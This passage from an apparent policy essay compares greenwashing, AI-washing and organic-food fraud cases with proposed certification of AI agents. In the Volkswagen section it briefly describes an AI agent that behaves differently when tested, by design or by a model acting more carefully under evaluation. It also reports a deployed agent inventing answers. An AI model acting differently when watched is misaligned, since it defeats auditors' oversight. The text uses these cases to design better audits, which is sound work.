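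Kohl's agreed to pay $2.5 million and Walmart $3 million, by far the largest penalties for such claims at the time. Both had received letters from the FTC in 2010 warning them about this practice, according to the Department of Justice's *Kohl's and Walmart Agree to Pay $5.5 Million in Combined Penalties*. Those letters presumably made it easier to show that the retailers knew the claims were deceptive. The settlements forbid the retailers to call a textile bamboo, or to claim that its bamboo origin benefits the environment, unless they have evidence, and require them to keep records of their compliance.

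Both retailers can sell the same sheets if they call them "rayon made from bamboo", a description the FTC accepts. The accurate label protects shoppers, who can now decide whether they want rayon, but it doesn't help people who live near the factory unless sales fall.

### DWS and its research analysts

DWS, an asset manager that Deutsche Bank controls, made claims about how its staff worked, which is harder to check than what a fabric is made of. Its American subsidiary told clients that its analysts had to consider ESG risks in their research and recommendations. The SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023) describes a magazine interview that DWS paid for, titled "When ESG is in your DNA". In it, an executive said that every DWS investment team used the company's ESG rating tool. DWS's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most" before publication, but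 the published article still said "every", and DWS didn't notice.

DWS had no reliable way to check whether analysts followed its ESG policy. When staff sampled research notes written in 2020, only about 54% of those on shares and 21% of those on bonds and similar investments mentioned ESG criteria. Analysts could have considered ESG risks without writing about them, and DWS's staff could not tell whether they had. The SEC did not have to determine this, because DWS had told clients that its analysts considered ESG risks, and it lacked the controls to make sure they did. DWS also left both the policy and the interview online after seeing these results.

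In September 2023, DWS agreed to pay $19 million over its ESG statements, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It paid another $6 million over its money-laundering controls, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023). Apart from its dedicated ESG funds, the subsidiary's mutual funds and retail accounts held about $70 billion at the end of 2021, so the ESG penalty was less than three cents for every $100 of those assets.

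In April 2025, Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS another €25 million ($27 million) over the same behaviour (Claims Journal, *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case*, 2025). They objected to claims that DWS was a "leader" in ESG, and said a company's public statements must not go beyond what it can put into practice (Terra Daily). DWS accepted the fine, which it said was for a negligent administrative offence. The investigation may have worried other executives more than either penalty did. The chief executive, Asoka Wöhrmann, resigned after officials raided the company's offices in 2022 (IPE).

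In September 2021, DWS added an ESG section to its research template and required analysts to complete it. It later clarified which supervisors had to check their work. These steps changed its procedures and not just its labels, but an analyst could still fill in the section with a stock sentence and recommend the same bond.

DWS could also have stopped advertising the policy. The Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Levies $19‑Million Fine on Deutsche Bank Subsidiary* explains that advisers did not need an ESG policy, but had to follow any policy they had. An insurer that promises policyholders a specialist's review of every refused claim would likewise have to carry out the reviews or withdraw the promise.

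### Generic green claims in Europe

EU legislators have gone further than the Green Guides by banning some claims outright. Since 27 September 2026, under Directive 2024/825, a company selling to consumers may not use a generic claim such as "eco-friendly" or "green" unless it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It also may not call a product climate-neutral on the basis of emission cuts it paid for elsewhere. An authority doesn't have to show that either claim misled anyone.

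A claim is no longer generic if the company specifies it clearly and prominently in the same place. The directive contrasts "climate-friendly packaging" with a statement that all the energy used to produce the packaging comes from renewable sources. A similar rule for AI could require a vendor that calls its software "autonomous" to list, next to the word, the actions the software takes without approval. That would make the claim easier to test, but the vendor could choose a true but unimportant example, such as filing documents, and hope buyers assume the software also makes payments without approval.

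The Green Claims Directive, which the European Commission proposed in March 2023, would have required companies to support specific environmental claims with scientific evidence and have an independent body check the claims before publication. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, citing the burden on the smallest companies. Negotiations stopped, and the proposal does not appear to have become law.

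Authorities can still demand evidence for a specific claim, but usually only after the company has started using it in marketing. Advance checks would have prevented more false claims, but they would have cost a small honest company nearly as much per claim as a large one, so the Commission's concern was reasonable.

### People doing the AI's work

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data to improve an AI that predicted which companies would succeed. In 2021 it admitted to the SEC's examiners that it had not used the data this way, but it kept making the claim. Like Tesla, it had given its regulator a more accurate description than it gave its customers. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the description. Delphia paid $225,000 and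 Global Predictions $175,000, and both agreed to an order against further violations.

In January 2025, the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, which had sold its shares to the public. Presto sold restaurants a voice system for drive-through orders and said the system eliminated the need for human order takers. The SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders, and that the first systems ran on another company's technology, which Presto had not disclosed. Presto paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

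Three months later, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on almost any shopping website without human help. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were entering the orders by hand.

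The claims about Presto and Nate were easy to test by counting the orders the software completed without a person. The same kind of count would expose under-labeling, but a policyholder whose insurance claim is refused is less likely to know to ask for one than an investor who lost money on Nate.

### The FTC and AI agents

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, an Arizona company that sold telephone software to small businesses. According to *Federal Trade Commission v. Air Ai Technologies, Inc* (2025), Air AI said its software could hold conversations of up to 40 minutes, "autonomously take actions" in more than 5,000 applications, and replace sales staff with AI agents that needed no management. The FTC alleged that the software often could not place a call, schedule an appointment or take down an email address, and that customers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller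 might ask.

One customer spent months developing a test agent to answer questions about a building company's floor plans. The agent read out parts of its script that it wasn't supposed to say, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers when the script had none.

Air AI charged $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of software and business coaching, and up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the software. The FTC alleged that customers lost roughly $19 million in total. In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with a judgment of $18 million, nearly all of it suspended because the defendants could not pay. They had to pay $50,000, about a quarter of 1% of the alleged losses. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities.

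Air AI had made specific promises, and many of the charges concerned earnings and refunds, so the FTC did not have to decide what counts as an agent. The case is therefore a weak guide to how regulators would treat a vendor whose software works but needs more supervision than "agent" suggests. No regulator appears to have brought a case that depended mainly on that word.

Another FTC case, announced in May 2026, involved Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, which had told businesses that their "Active Listening" service used AI to target advertisements based on conversations overheard by people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the firms were actually reselling email lists at a large markup. If the service had worked as advertised, collecting people's conversations without proper consent would itself have broken the law.

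Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. The smaller firms had supplied Cox with misleading marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions, so the FTC also charged them with providing the means to deceive. On the same theory, a developer that gives resellers exaggerated advertisements about its agents could be liable for what the resellers tell customers.

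A developer faces less risk of a penalty when its product merely could help others deceive. In late 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a maker of AI writing software that customers could use to produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had opposed the order because it penalised the maker of a general-purpose tool for what other people might do with it.

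Law firms disagree on how many AI-washing cases the FTC has brought. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the Cox action as the thirteenth since 2024, while Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. They may differ over whether to include ordinary get-rich schemes that mention AI. DLA Piper also found that seven of the last eight cases on its list involved claims made to other businesses.

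Companies can also exaggerate autonomy to avoid blame. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. Ferguson took a position similar to the tribunal's in September 2026, comparing an agent to a tool that does what somebody tells it. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised each task and what permissions the agent had. An insurer could not then excuse a wrongful refusal by saying the agent had decided by itself.

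### How common agent washing is

*Agent Washing* (2026), a memo by lawyers at the American firm Debevoise, uses "agent washing" to mean calling ordinary automation agentic or exaggerating how autonomous, reliable or profitable an agent is. The lawyers call "agent" an unusually elastic term, because companies apply it both to a chatbot that makes a single request to another program and to a system that plans and acts across a whole company's software. They consider specific claims riskier than vague ones for the company that makes them. Anyone with the records can check whether an agent "reviews contracts", but would struggle to check whether it "assists with analysis".

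The research firm Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling AI agents offered real ones. Gartner does not appear to have published a list of the vendors, its criteria or how it examined the products, so outsiders can't check the number. The market has also changed a good deal since then. PYMNTS's *How to Recognize ‘Agent Washing’ Before AI Leaves You out to Dry* reported the figure as 130 systems rather than vendors, although a single vendor can sell several systems.

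The choice of criteria could change the number greatly. Akhil Sahai, an executive at the software company Kanverse.ai quoted by PYMNTS, would not call a system an agent unless it can improve with experience. Sagi Eliyahu, whose company Tonkean sells software for coordinating agents, would exclude a product that works only inside its own system. The insurer's claims software might fail both tests and still pay thousands of claims unattended. Strict criteria protect buyers from hype, but a vendor could cite them to tell a regulator that its product is not an agent.

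### When companies say too little

A company that keeps quiet is much less likely to break these laws. If the vendor deletes "autonomous" from its sales page without replacing it, customers may have no false claim to complain about. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction for investors in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). It held that they cannot sue under the main securities-fraud rule over pure silence, only over an omission that makes something the company did say misleading.

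Penalties for exaggeration might encourage silence. In *Greenwash* (2011), the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled a company that can publish all its environmental results, only its successes, or nothing. When a result is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the company is hiding a failure or doesn't know the result. An activist group may investigate the company and punish it for hiding failures. In the model, this threat makes the company disclose less under certain conditions.

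A simplified example with invented figures shows why. A company has carried out two environmental projects, and one succeeded. The table gives how many successes investors would expect after each kind of announcement, depending on the company's reputation.

| What the company publishes | Good reputation | Poor reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the success | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Both results | 1.0 | 1.0 |

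Without any penalty, both companies do best by publishing only the success. If the risk of punishment lowers the value of this option by 0.3, it falls to 1.4 for the company with a good reputation, which then does better by publishing nothing and so becomes less open. The value falls to 0.9 for the company with a poor reputation, which becomes more open because it now does better by publishing both results.

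Companies do keep quiet about their green efforts, but it is less clear that they do so to avoid liability. South Pole, which sells carbon credits and climate advice, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022. Nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. Fear of greenwashing accusations is one plausible reason. Political hostility to ESG is another, and may also be why the American managers renamed their funds.

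Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2017), in *Greenhushing*, examined 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District and found that they communicated only 30% of their sustainability practices. The businesses worried about putting off guests on holiday, and liability played little part in their silence. This kind of silence would probably continue even if the law became more lenient.

Lyon and Maxwell also suggest that an environmental management system can make silence less attractive to a company. Outsiders know that the company measures its results, so they are more likely to take a missing result for a bad one. Compulsory logs for agents could have the same effect. If everyone knew that the insurer recorded how long its clerks spent on each claim, a refusal to disclose the average would look suspicious.

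The Debevoise lawyers warn that a company can mislead investors by promoting agents without disclosing material limits, such as unreliable results, security weaknesses or a need for human review. If the insurer told investors that agents had cut the cost of handling claims by a third, but omitted that customers overturn a quarter of the refusals on appeal, investors could argue that the omission made the statement misleading. They would have a weaker case if the insurer had never mentioned agents.

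A company can also make a false claim by understating a risk. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals AI software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general of Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to tell customers more about how it calculated such figures and about the software's limits.

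The FTC could use the same reasoning against some under-labeling. If the insurer advertises that a specialist reviews every refusal and nobody does, the statement is as deceptive as a false claim of autonomy, provided that it matters to people choosing a policy. Consumer law is harder to apply to a false compliance file because customers never see it. A regulator would need a separate rule against misleading the authorities, such as the EU AI Act's fine for misclassifying a system to avoid the Act's requirements. It would also first have to learn that the system existed.

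## Certified labels: organic food and eco-labels

Consumer law usually deals with a false claim after customers have paid. Certification can catch it earlier, because a seller has to satisfy an outside body before using a protected word or logo. A legislature could protect a term such as "supervised agent" and impose lighter duties on vendors certified to use it. This would help only if certifiers could tell supervised agents from unsupervised ones and had a reason to report what they found.

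### How organic certification works in the United States

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) controls the use of the word "organic" on food. Its standard mostly concerns how farmers produce the food. Crop farmers must avoid most synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, starting three years before their first organic harvest, and may not plant genetically modified seed. The USDA accredits certifiers, which approve each farm's written plan. Certifiers also inspect each farm at least once a year, according to The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history*. Farmers keep records of what they put on each field and where they sold the harvest, so an inspector can trace a load of grain back to the land where it grew.

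Processed foods fall into tiers based on their share of organic ingredients. A maker may call a product "organic" and print the USDA seal on it if at least 95% of the ingredients are organic. If at least 70% are, the maker may write "made with organic" and name the ingredients, but may not use the seal. Below 70%, the word "organic" may appear only in the ingredient list. The percentages leave out water and salt, so a soup maker can't reach 95% by adding water.

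An AI law that used percentages would need a similar exclusion. Suppose it gave lighter duties to any system whose users approved at least 95% of its actions. An insurer whose software paid all 1,000 claims without a clerk's approval could still reach 95% by having clerks approve 19,000 changes of address. Counting only payments and refusals would prevent this.

Laboratory tests usually can't show whether corn is organic. A conventional farmer may have sprayed so long before the harvest that no detectable residue remains, while an organic crop may carry traces of a neighbour's spray. The rules therefore tolerate unavoidable residues of banned pesticides up to 5% of the legal limit for ordinary food. Certifiers must test samples from at least 5% of the farms and businesses they certify each year. These tests can expose cheating, but a clean result doesn't prove that the farmer followed the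 rules. According to Salina Post (2020), the system largely depends on honest farmers and on inspectors who review the paperwork thoroughly.

Certifiers of AI agents would have the same difficulty checking for human review, since a refusal letter looks the same whether or not a clerk read the claim. They would have to examine how the office works, using logs, staffing records and interviews.

Organic certifiers take payment from the companies they certify, so they have the same conflict of interest that certifiers under the AI AGENT Act would have. The USDA audits their work, as MPR News' *Can you trust that organic label on imported food?* (2014) explains.

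### How Randy Constant sold ordinary grain as organic

Randy Constant, a Missouri grain dealer, ran the largest organic fraud that American prosecutors had uncovered. *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa, reports that he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017 and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic. Constant admitted that the scheme involved at least $142 million in sales. In 2016, he sold the equivalent of about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States. Most of the grain fed chickens and cattle, so shoppers paid organic prices for meat that wasn't organic.

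Constant had certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri and told customers that the grain came from them. Some of it came from other growers, some came from certified fields that had been sprayed with banned chemicals, and some was a mixture of organic and non-organic grain. Three Nebraska farmers who supplied him received more than $10 million. In August 2019 a judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison and the farmers to between 3 and 24 months.

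The real fields made the fraud hard to notice because a buyer who asked for proof could see a genuine certificate. Food Processing's *Fake Organics, Real Pain* points out that Constant sold more grain than his land could have grown. Real Organic Project's *The Great Organic Food Fraud* recommends printing the certified acreage on each certificate so that buyers can spot an impossible volume.

That would catch only some frauds. Suppose a farmer has 500 certified acres that yield 130 bushels each, or 65,000 bushels a year, and sells 30,000 bushels to each of ten buyers. Each buyer could check the acreage and find the purchase plausible. Only someone who added up all ten sales would see that the farmer had sold 300,000 bushels.

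A laboratory test had given an early warning in 2007, when a processor lost $100,000 on a shipment of supposedly organic soybeans that turned out to contain genetically modified ones. Constant had signed the shipping document but denied wrongdoing. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet* says that Nevada's state certifier investigated without result and the USDA did nothing. The test could not show where the beans came from or how many other shipments were falsely labeled.

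An inspector could check human review of an agent's decisions with the same arithmetic used for acres and bushels. If an insurer says that its clerks spend ten minutes on each of 2,000 refusals a week, that work would take about 333 hours a week, or roughly nine full-time clerks. If the insurer has only two clerks, the claim must be false, even if each record looks in order. As with the ten grain buyers, the inspector would need the totals for the whole office, because two clerks could easily have reviewed any one customer's refusals.

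### Checks on traders and imports

The USDA tightened enforcement of its organic standards with the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which businesses have had to follow since March 2024. Many brokers and traders who had been exempt must now be certified, and every shipment of organic food into the country needs an electronic import certificate. Certifiers must inspect at least 5% of their clients without warning each year. At annual inspections, they must also compare the amount of organic product a business has sold with the amount it grew or bought.

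Certifying more traders would probably not have stopped Constant, who already had certified land and was willing to lie about it. Comparing quantities would have been harder for him to evade, because he would have needed false purchase records for millions of bushels and suppliers whose own records matched. It would do less to catch a farmer who breaks the rules on certified land and sells a plausible amount. Mark Haines, an Iowa farmer, did this by planting treated seed, which organic rules prohibit, and received 33 months in prison, according to *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Iowa.

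It is hard to measure how much fraud the new rule prevents. If organic imports fell after March 2024, dishonest exporters might have left the market, or honest ones might have struggled with the paperwork. A rise in cancelled certificates could mean more fraud or better inspections. The USDA would learn more by choosing businesses at random each year, checking their quantities the same way, and publishing the share that failed.

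For AI agents, the equivalent of an uncertified trader is an intermediary between the developer and the user. A reseller might buy a certified claims agent, connect it to another payments system without an approval step, and sell it under the original certificate. A scheme that certified only developers would not cover the reseller's changes.

### Energy Star's fictitious products

Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, certifies a property that a laboratory can measure, but until 2010 the programme mostly accepted manufacturers' results without checking them. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star by setting up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators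 then sought the label for 20 products that did not exist.

Energy Star approved 15 of the 20 products the investigators submitted, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, described in its application as "surprisingly quiet". The online system flagged only unusual efficiency figures, and the clock's were plausible, so probably nobody read the description. When the investigators claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on the market, an official asked them to confirm the figure and accepted an email saying it was right.

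Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Energy Star rejected a ventilating fan after checking with the testing body named in the application, which had never tested it. It also rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from a designated laboratory. Officials asked the fake company whether its room air cleaner met a safety standard but never checked with the laboratory that certified products to that standard. They approved the air cleaner, although the picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. Energy Star never answered the application for the fourth product, a string of lights.

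GAO's test showed that a company willing to lie could get the label, and such companies are the ones a certifier most needs to stop. The test did not measure how many real products failed the standard. EPA and DOE's *U.S. EPA, DOE Announce Changes to Bolster ENERGY STAR Program* (2010) cited an audit in which 98% of the products tested complied fully. Most manufacturers were probably honest, or at least worried about rivals, who sometimes tested each other's appliances and complained.

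Three weeks after the investigation became public, the two agencies that ran Energy Star ended automatic approval and announced that every product would need a test from an accredited laboratory by the end of the year. They had already begun strengthening the programme, so GAO's investigation was not the only cause. Since 2011, an independent body has also had to certify each product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*.

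Certifiers now test products again after they go on sale. Each year they must retest at least 10% of models in most categories, and at least 5% in others, such as computers and televisions. According to ENERGY STAR, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can choose up to half of these models, and the certifiers pick the rest at random. In 2023 they tested more than 1,200 products and disqualified 74, or about 6%. The failure rate among all labelled products may differ, since the EPA may nominate models it already suspects, but some products failed after passing an independent test before sale.

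A registry of AI agents that relied on developers' own forms would be open to the same fraud. Officials could catch some of it with little effort by asking the testing laboratory whether it had tested the agent, as they did with the fan. But they would have no laboratory to ask if the developer had self-attested, as the AI AGENT Act would allow. Somebody should also read the agent's description, because an agent with plausible test scores might have permissions that make no sense for its stated job.

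### Volkswagen and the empty vacuum cleaner

Accurate measurements of a product can still mislead if it behaves differently in the laboratory than in normal use. Volkswagen designed software to make its diesel cars do this. Regulators tested cars on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds, and the software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

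In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations for more than a year. In September 2015 it admitted installing the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. The EU has since added road tests to its approval process.

Both the emissions test that Volkswagen evaded and the one that exposed the company were functional tests. The researchers' test worked because the company's software did not recognise it. GAO reported that appliance makers could also use computer controls to manipulate the results of energy tests.

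An AI vendor could copy Volkswagen with very little code by making its claims agent require a clerk's approval only when it runs on the certifier's computers. A model might also behave more carefully during a test without anyone having programmed it to, which would be harder to find because the code would contain no hidden instruction. In both cases, a certifier would do better to choose at random from the copies customers are already using and compare their payment records with what the agent did in the laboratory.

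A test can also mislead without any deception by the manufacturer. From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the EU carried an energy label based on tests with an empty dust bag or container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, objected that some machines lose suction or use more energy as they fill with dust. The European Commission answered that different laboratories could not yet reproduce the results of tests with a full bag. In November 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the label, ruling that the Commission had to use a method as close as possible to actual conditions of use. The labels disappeared from shops the following January.

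The Commission's concern was reasonable, since a manufacturer can hardly comply with a test that gives a different result in each laboratory. Certifiers of agents would also have to choose between repeatable tests and realistic ones. They could easily repeat a test in which a fresh copy of the insurer's agent handles twenty short claims. In use, however, the agent might have weeks of stored notes and incomplete files, and might deal with policyholders who try to talk it into paying. A certifier could compare products using the standard claims, and use samples of real work to decide whether the agent should keep its label.

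### When a certified product changes

The refrigerator a customer buys is usually much the same as the one tested in the laboratory. A maker that changes a model in a way that alters its energy use must send new data to the EPA, according to ENERGY STAR's *ES Enhanced Testing and Verification Presentation*. The rule is sensible for refrigerators because an engineer can usually predict whether a new compressor will use more electricity and can measure the difference in a day.

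A vendor often can't predict how a new language model will change an agent's decisions. If it had to report only changes that affected the refusal of claims, it could honestly say that it expected no effect and find out months later that refusals had doubled. The vendor should therefore have to report any new model, new tool, widening of permissions or removal of an approval step, whatever effect it expects.

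Certifiers could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. But any edit would change the fingerprint, whether it corrected a spelling mistake or removed the approval step. The fingerprint could also stay the same when the agent changed, because many agents send their requests to a model that runs on another company's computers. If that company replaced the model, the vendor's files would not change. The certificate would need to name the version of the model, and the model's developer would have to tell vendors when the model changed.

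Retesting after every update would be expensive, and vendors might postpone security fixes to avoid it. A certifier could let vendors install urgent fixes at once and test them afterwards, but require a new test before any change that lets the agent do more without approval. The insurer's administrator can also switch off the approval rule in seconds, and the vendor may not know. The certificate should therefore cover a configuration and not just a product, so that it lapses for an insurer that changes that configuration.

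### The Gujarat audit experiment

A certifier could have good tests and still report false results to keep a client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how often environmental auditors did this and whether better incentives would stop them. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years. The new system had four parts:

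- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings closely.

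The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some factories that stayed in the old system. The results for particulate matter, a mixture of fine dust and soot, were very different from what the auditors had reported there.

| Particulate reading under the old system | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
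| Further below it | 20% | 22% |

The pile-up just below the limit resembles the one Ito and Sallee found in the weight of Japanese cars, but these auditors had changed only the numbers. Some had probably never taken the measurements. Factories under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Customers should be suspicious of an AI audit priced below the cost of running the tests for the same reason.

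Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately for the factories in the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives changed the reports and the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system than in the comparison group, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue for keeping those readings because other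 measurements at the same factories were also high.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and they had the most to fear, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a factory's electricity, for readings many times over the limit. Similarly, honest audits would do little to change how companies run their AI agents if regulators ignored the results.

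The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the treated factories got all four together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The parts probably also support each other. If a factory could still choose its auditor, auditors would have a reason to be lenient even with a fixed fee. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the numbers as before. Over time, the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they checked.

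Gujarat adopted a version of the system statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price. Academic auditors recheck the work, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

AI audits would be harder to organise this way. Every auditor in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, whereas an AI auditor may need access to a company's confidential code and weeks to understand its agent. Few firms may have the skills, and some of those will have worked for the company or its competitors. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A regulator could assign an AI auditor for three years and have a second firm repeat a few of its tests.

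### California's independent verifiers

California has started to build a certification system for AI. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, written by Senator Jerry McNerney. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law uses California's broad definition of AI, so a vendor can't exclude its product from the system by denying that it is an agent.

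The system is voluntary, so no company has to hire a verifier before it builds, sells or uses AI. Vendors that expect to pass are the most likely to volunteer, and a vendor whose software pays thousands of insurance claims unattended can stay away. The law could still affect that vendor if insurers required an assessment before buying, as shops require an organic certificate.

SB 813 adopts only part of what worked in Gujarat. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, but the fee may not depend on the result. A company can still choose its verifier and hire a more lenient one next time, so verifiers still have a financial incentive to give favorable results. The agency must create procedures for suspending verifiers, and these must take account of conflicts of interest and material misrepresentations in audit reports. But the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample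 of the verifiers' tests, so the agency may never learn that a report was false. The agency could still make random rechecks a condition of designation when it writes its criteria.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state law on AI without first joining a public register, where people can report an auditor's misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a job could write a favourable report and apply as soon as the audit ends. A general rule against conflicts of interest also applies.

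The legislature reduced the reward for an undeserved pass. According to Pillsbury, SB 813 as McNerney first proposed it in 2025 would have given certified developers a strong defence against some lawsuits. A company with a dangerous product would have gained a lot from lenient certification. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The change also gives careful developers less reason to pay for an assessment, which may leave the verifiers with few clients.

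The agency must state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but a vendor's customers are unlikely to read that page. They are more likely to see "assessed by a California-designated verifier" on the sales page and assume that the state has approved the product. GAO's fake companies benefited from this kind of trust when real businesses found two of them on Energy Star's list and tried to buy from them.

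SB 813 also sets no expiry date for an assessment and doesn't require a new one after an update. Unless the agency adds such a rule, a vendor could have its claims software assessed in January with the approval step switched on, change the model twice and remove the step by summer, and still advertise the January result in December.

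## Drafting a definition that survives a change of label

Audits and certificates protect people only if the law covers the right systems. To stop vendors from escaping a definition by rewording their product descriptions, legislators can borrow methods from tax and employment law, where companies have a much longer history of changing labels to save money.

### Substance over form

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell shares held by a company she owned. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she set up a second company, had the first one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it six days after creating it. She received the shares as the proceeds of a liquidation, which the law taxed more lightly. Each step followed the wording of the statute on corporate reorganisations. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court taxed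 her as if she had received a dividend anyway, because the second company had done no business and existed only to pass the shares to her.

The court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any legal means, so later courts had to decide which arrangements went too far. In 2010 Congress wrote a test into the tax code. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the federal income tax saved, and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

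An AI law could similarly require regulators to ignore any change to a product that makes no meaningful difference to the people the product affects. Regulators would then ignore the "approve all" button in the insurer's claims software, because the insurer refuses the same claims with or without it. They would take into account the removal of the software's permission to pay claims if clerks then decided those claims.

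The definition should leave out the part of the tax test about purpose. A vendor might remove an agent's permission to make payments only to escape the duties, and under the tax wording that change would not count. Congress has good reason to discourage deals made only to save tax, but a legislature that regulates agents wants vendors to make them safer, whatever their motive.

The main drawback of this approach is uncertainty. The 2010 statute leaves courts to decide when the doctrine is relevant, and an AI vendor could not be sure in advance that a regulator would consider its redesign meaningful. But the structure of the tax penalty is worth copying. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts on the return, and 40% otherwise. An AI law could likewise halve the fine for a vendor that had told the regulator why it thought its product was not covered.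 Companies would then have a reason to report doubtful cases, unlike employers under New York's hiring law.

### A presumption of coverage

Since January 2020, California has presumed that most workers are employees, whatever their contracts call them. To rebut the presumption, a company must prove all three parts of the ABC test: that it does not control how the worker does the job, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade in the same kind of work. The state's Supreme Court adopted the test for wage rules in *Dynamex* (2018), and the legislature extended it the next year in AB 5.

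Like SB 947, the presumption puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records. It also makes relabeling difficult, because the worker is an employee if the company fails any one part of the test. A courier company can let its couriers choose their own hours and still fail, since delivering parcels is its business. Colorado similarly presumes that a score influenced a decision, although an employer can rebut this with evidence of a real review.

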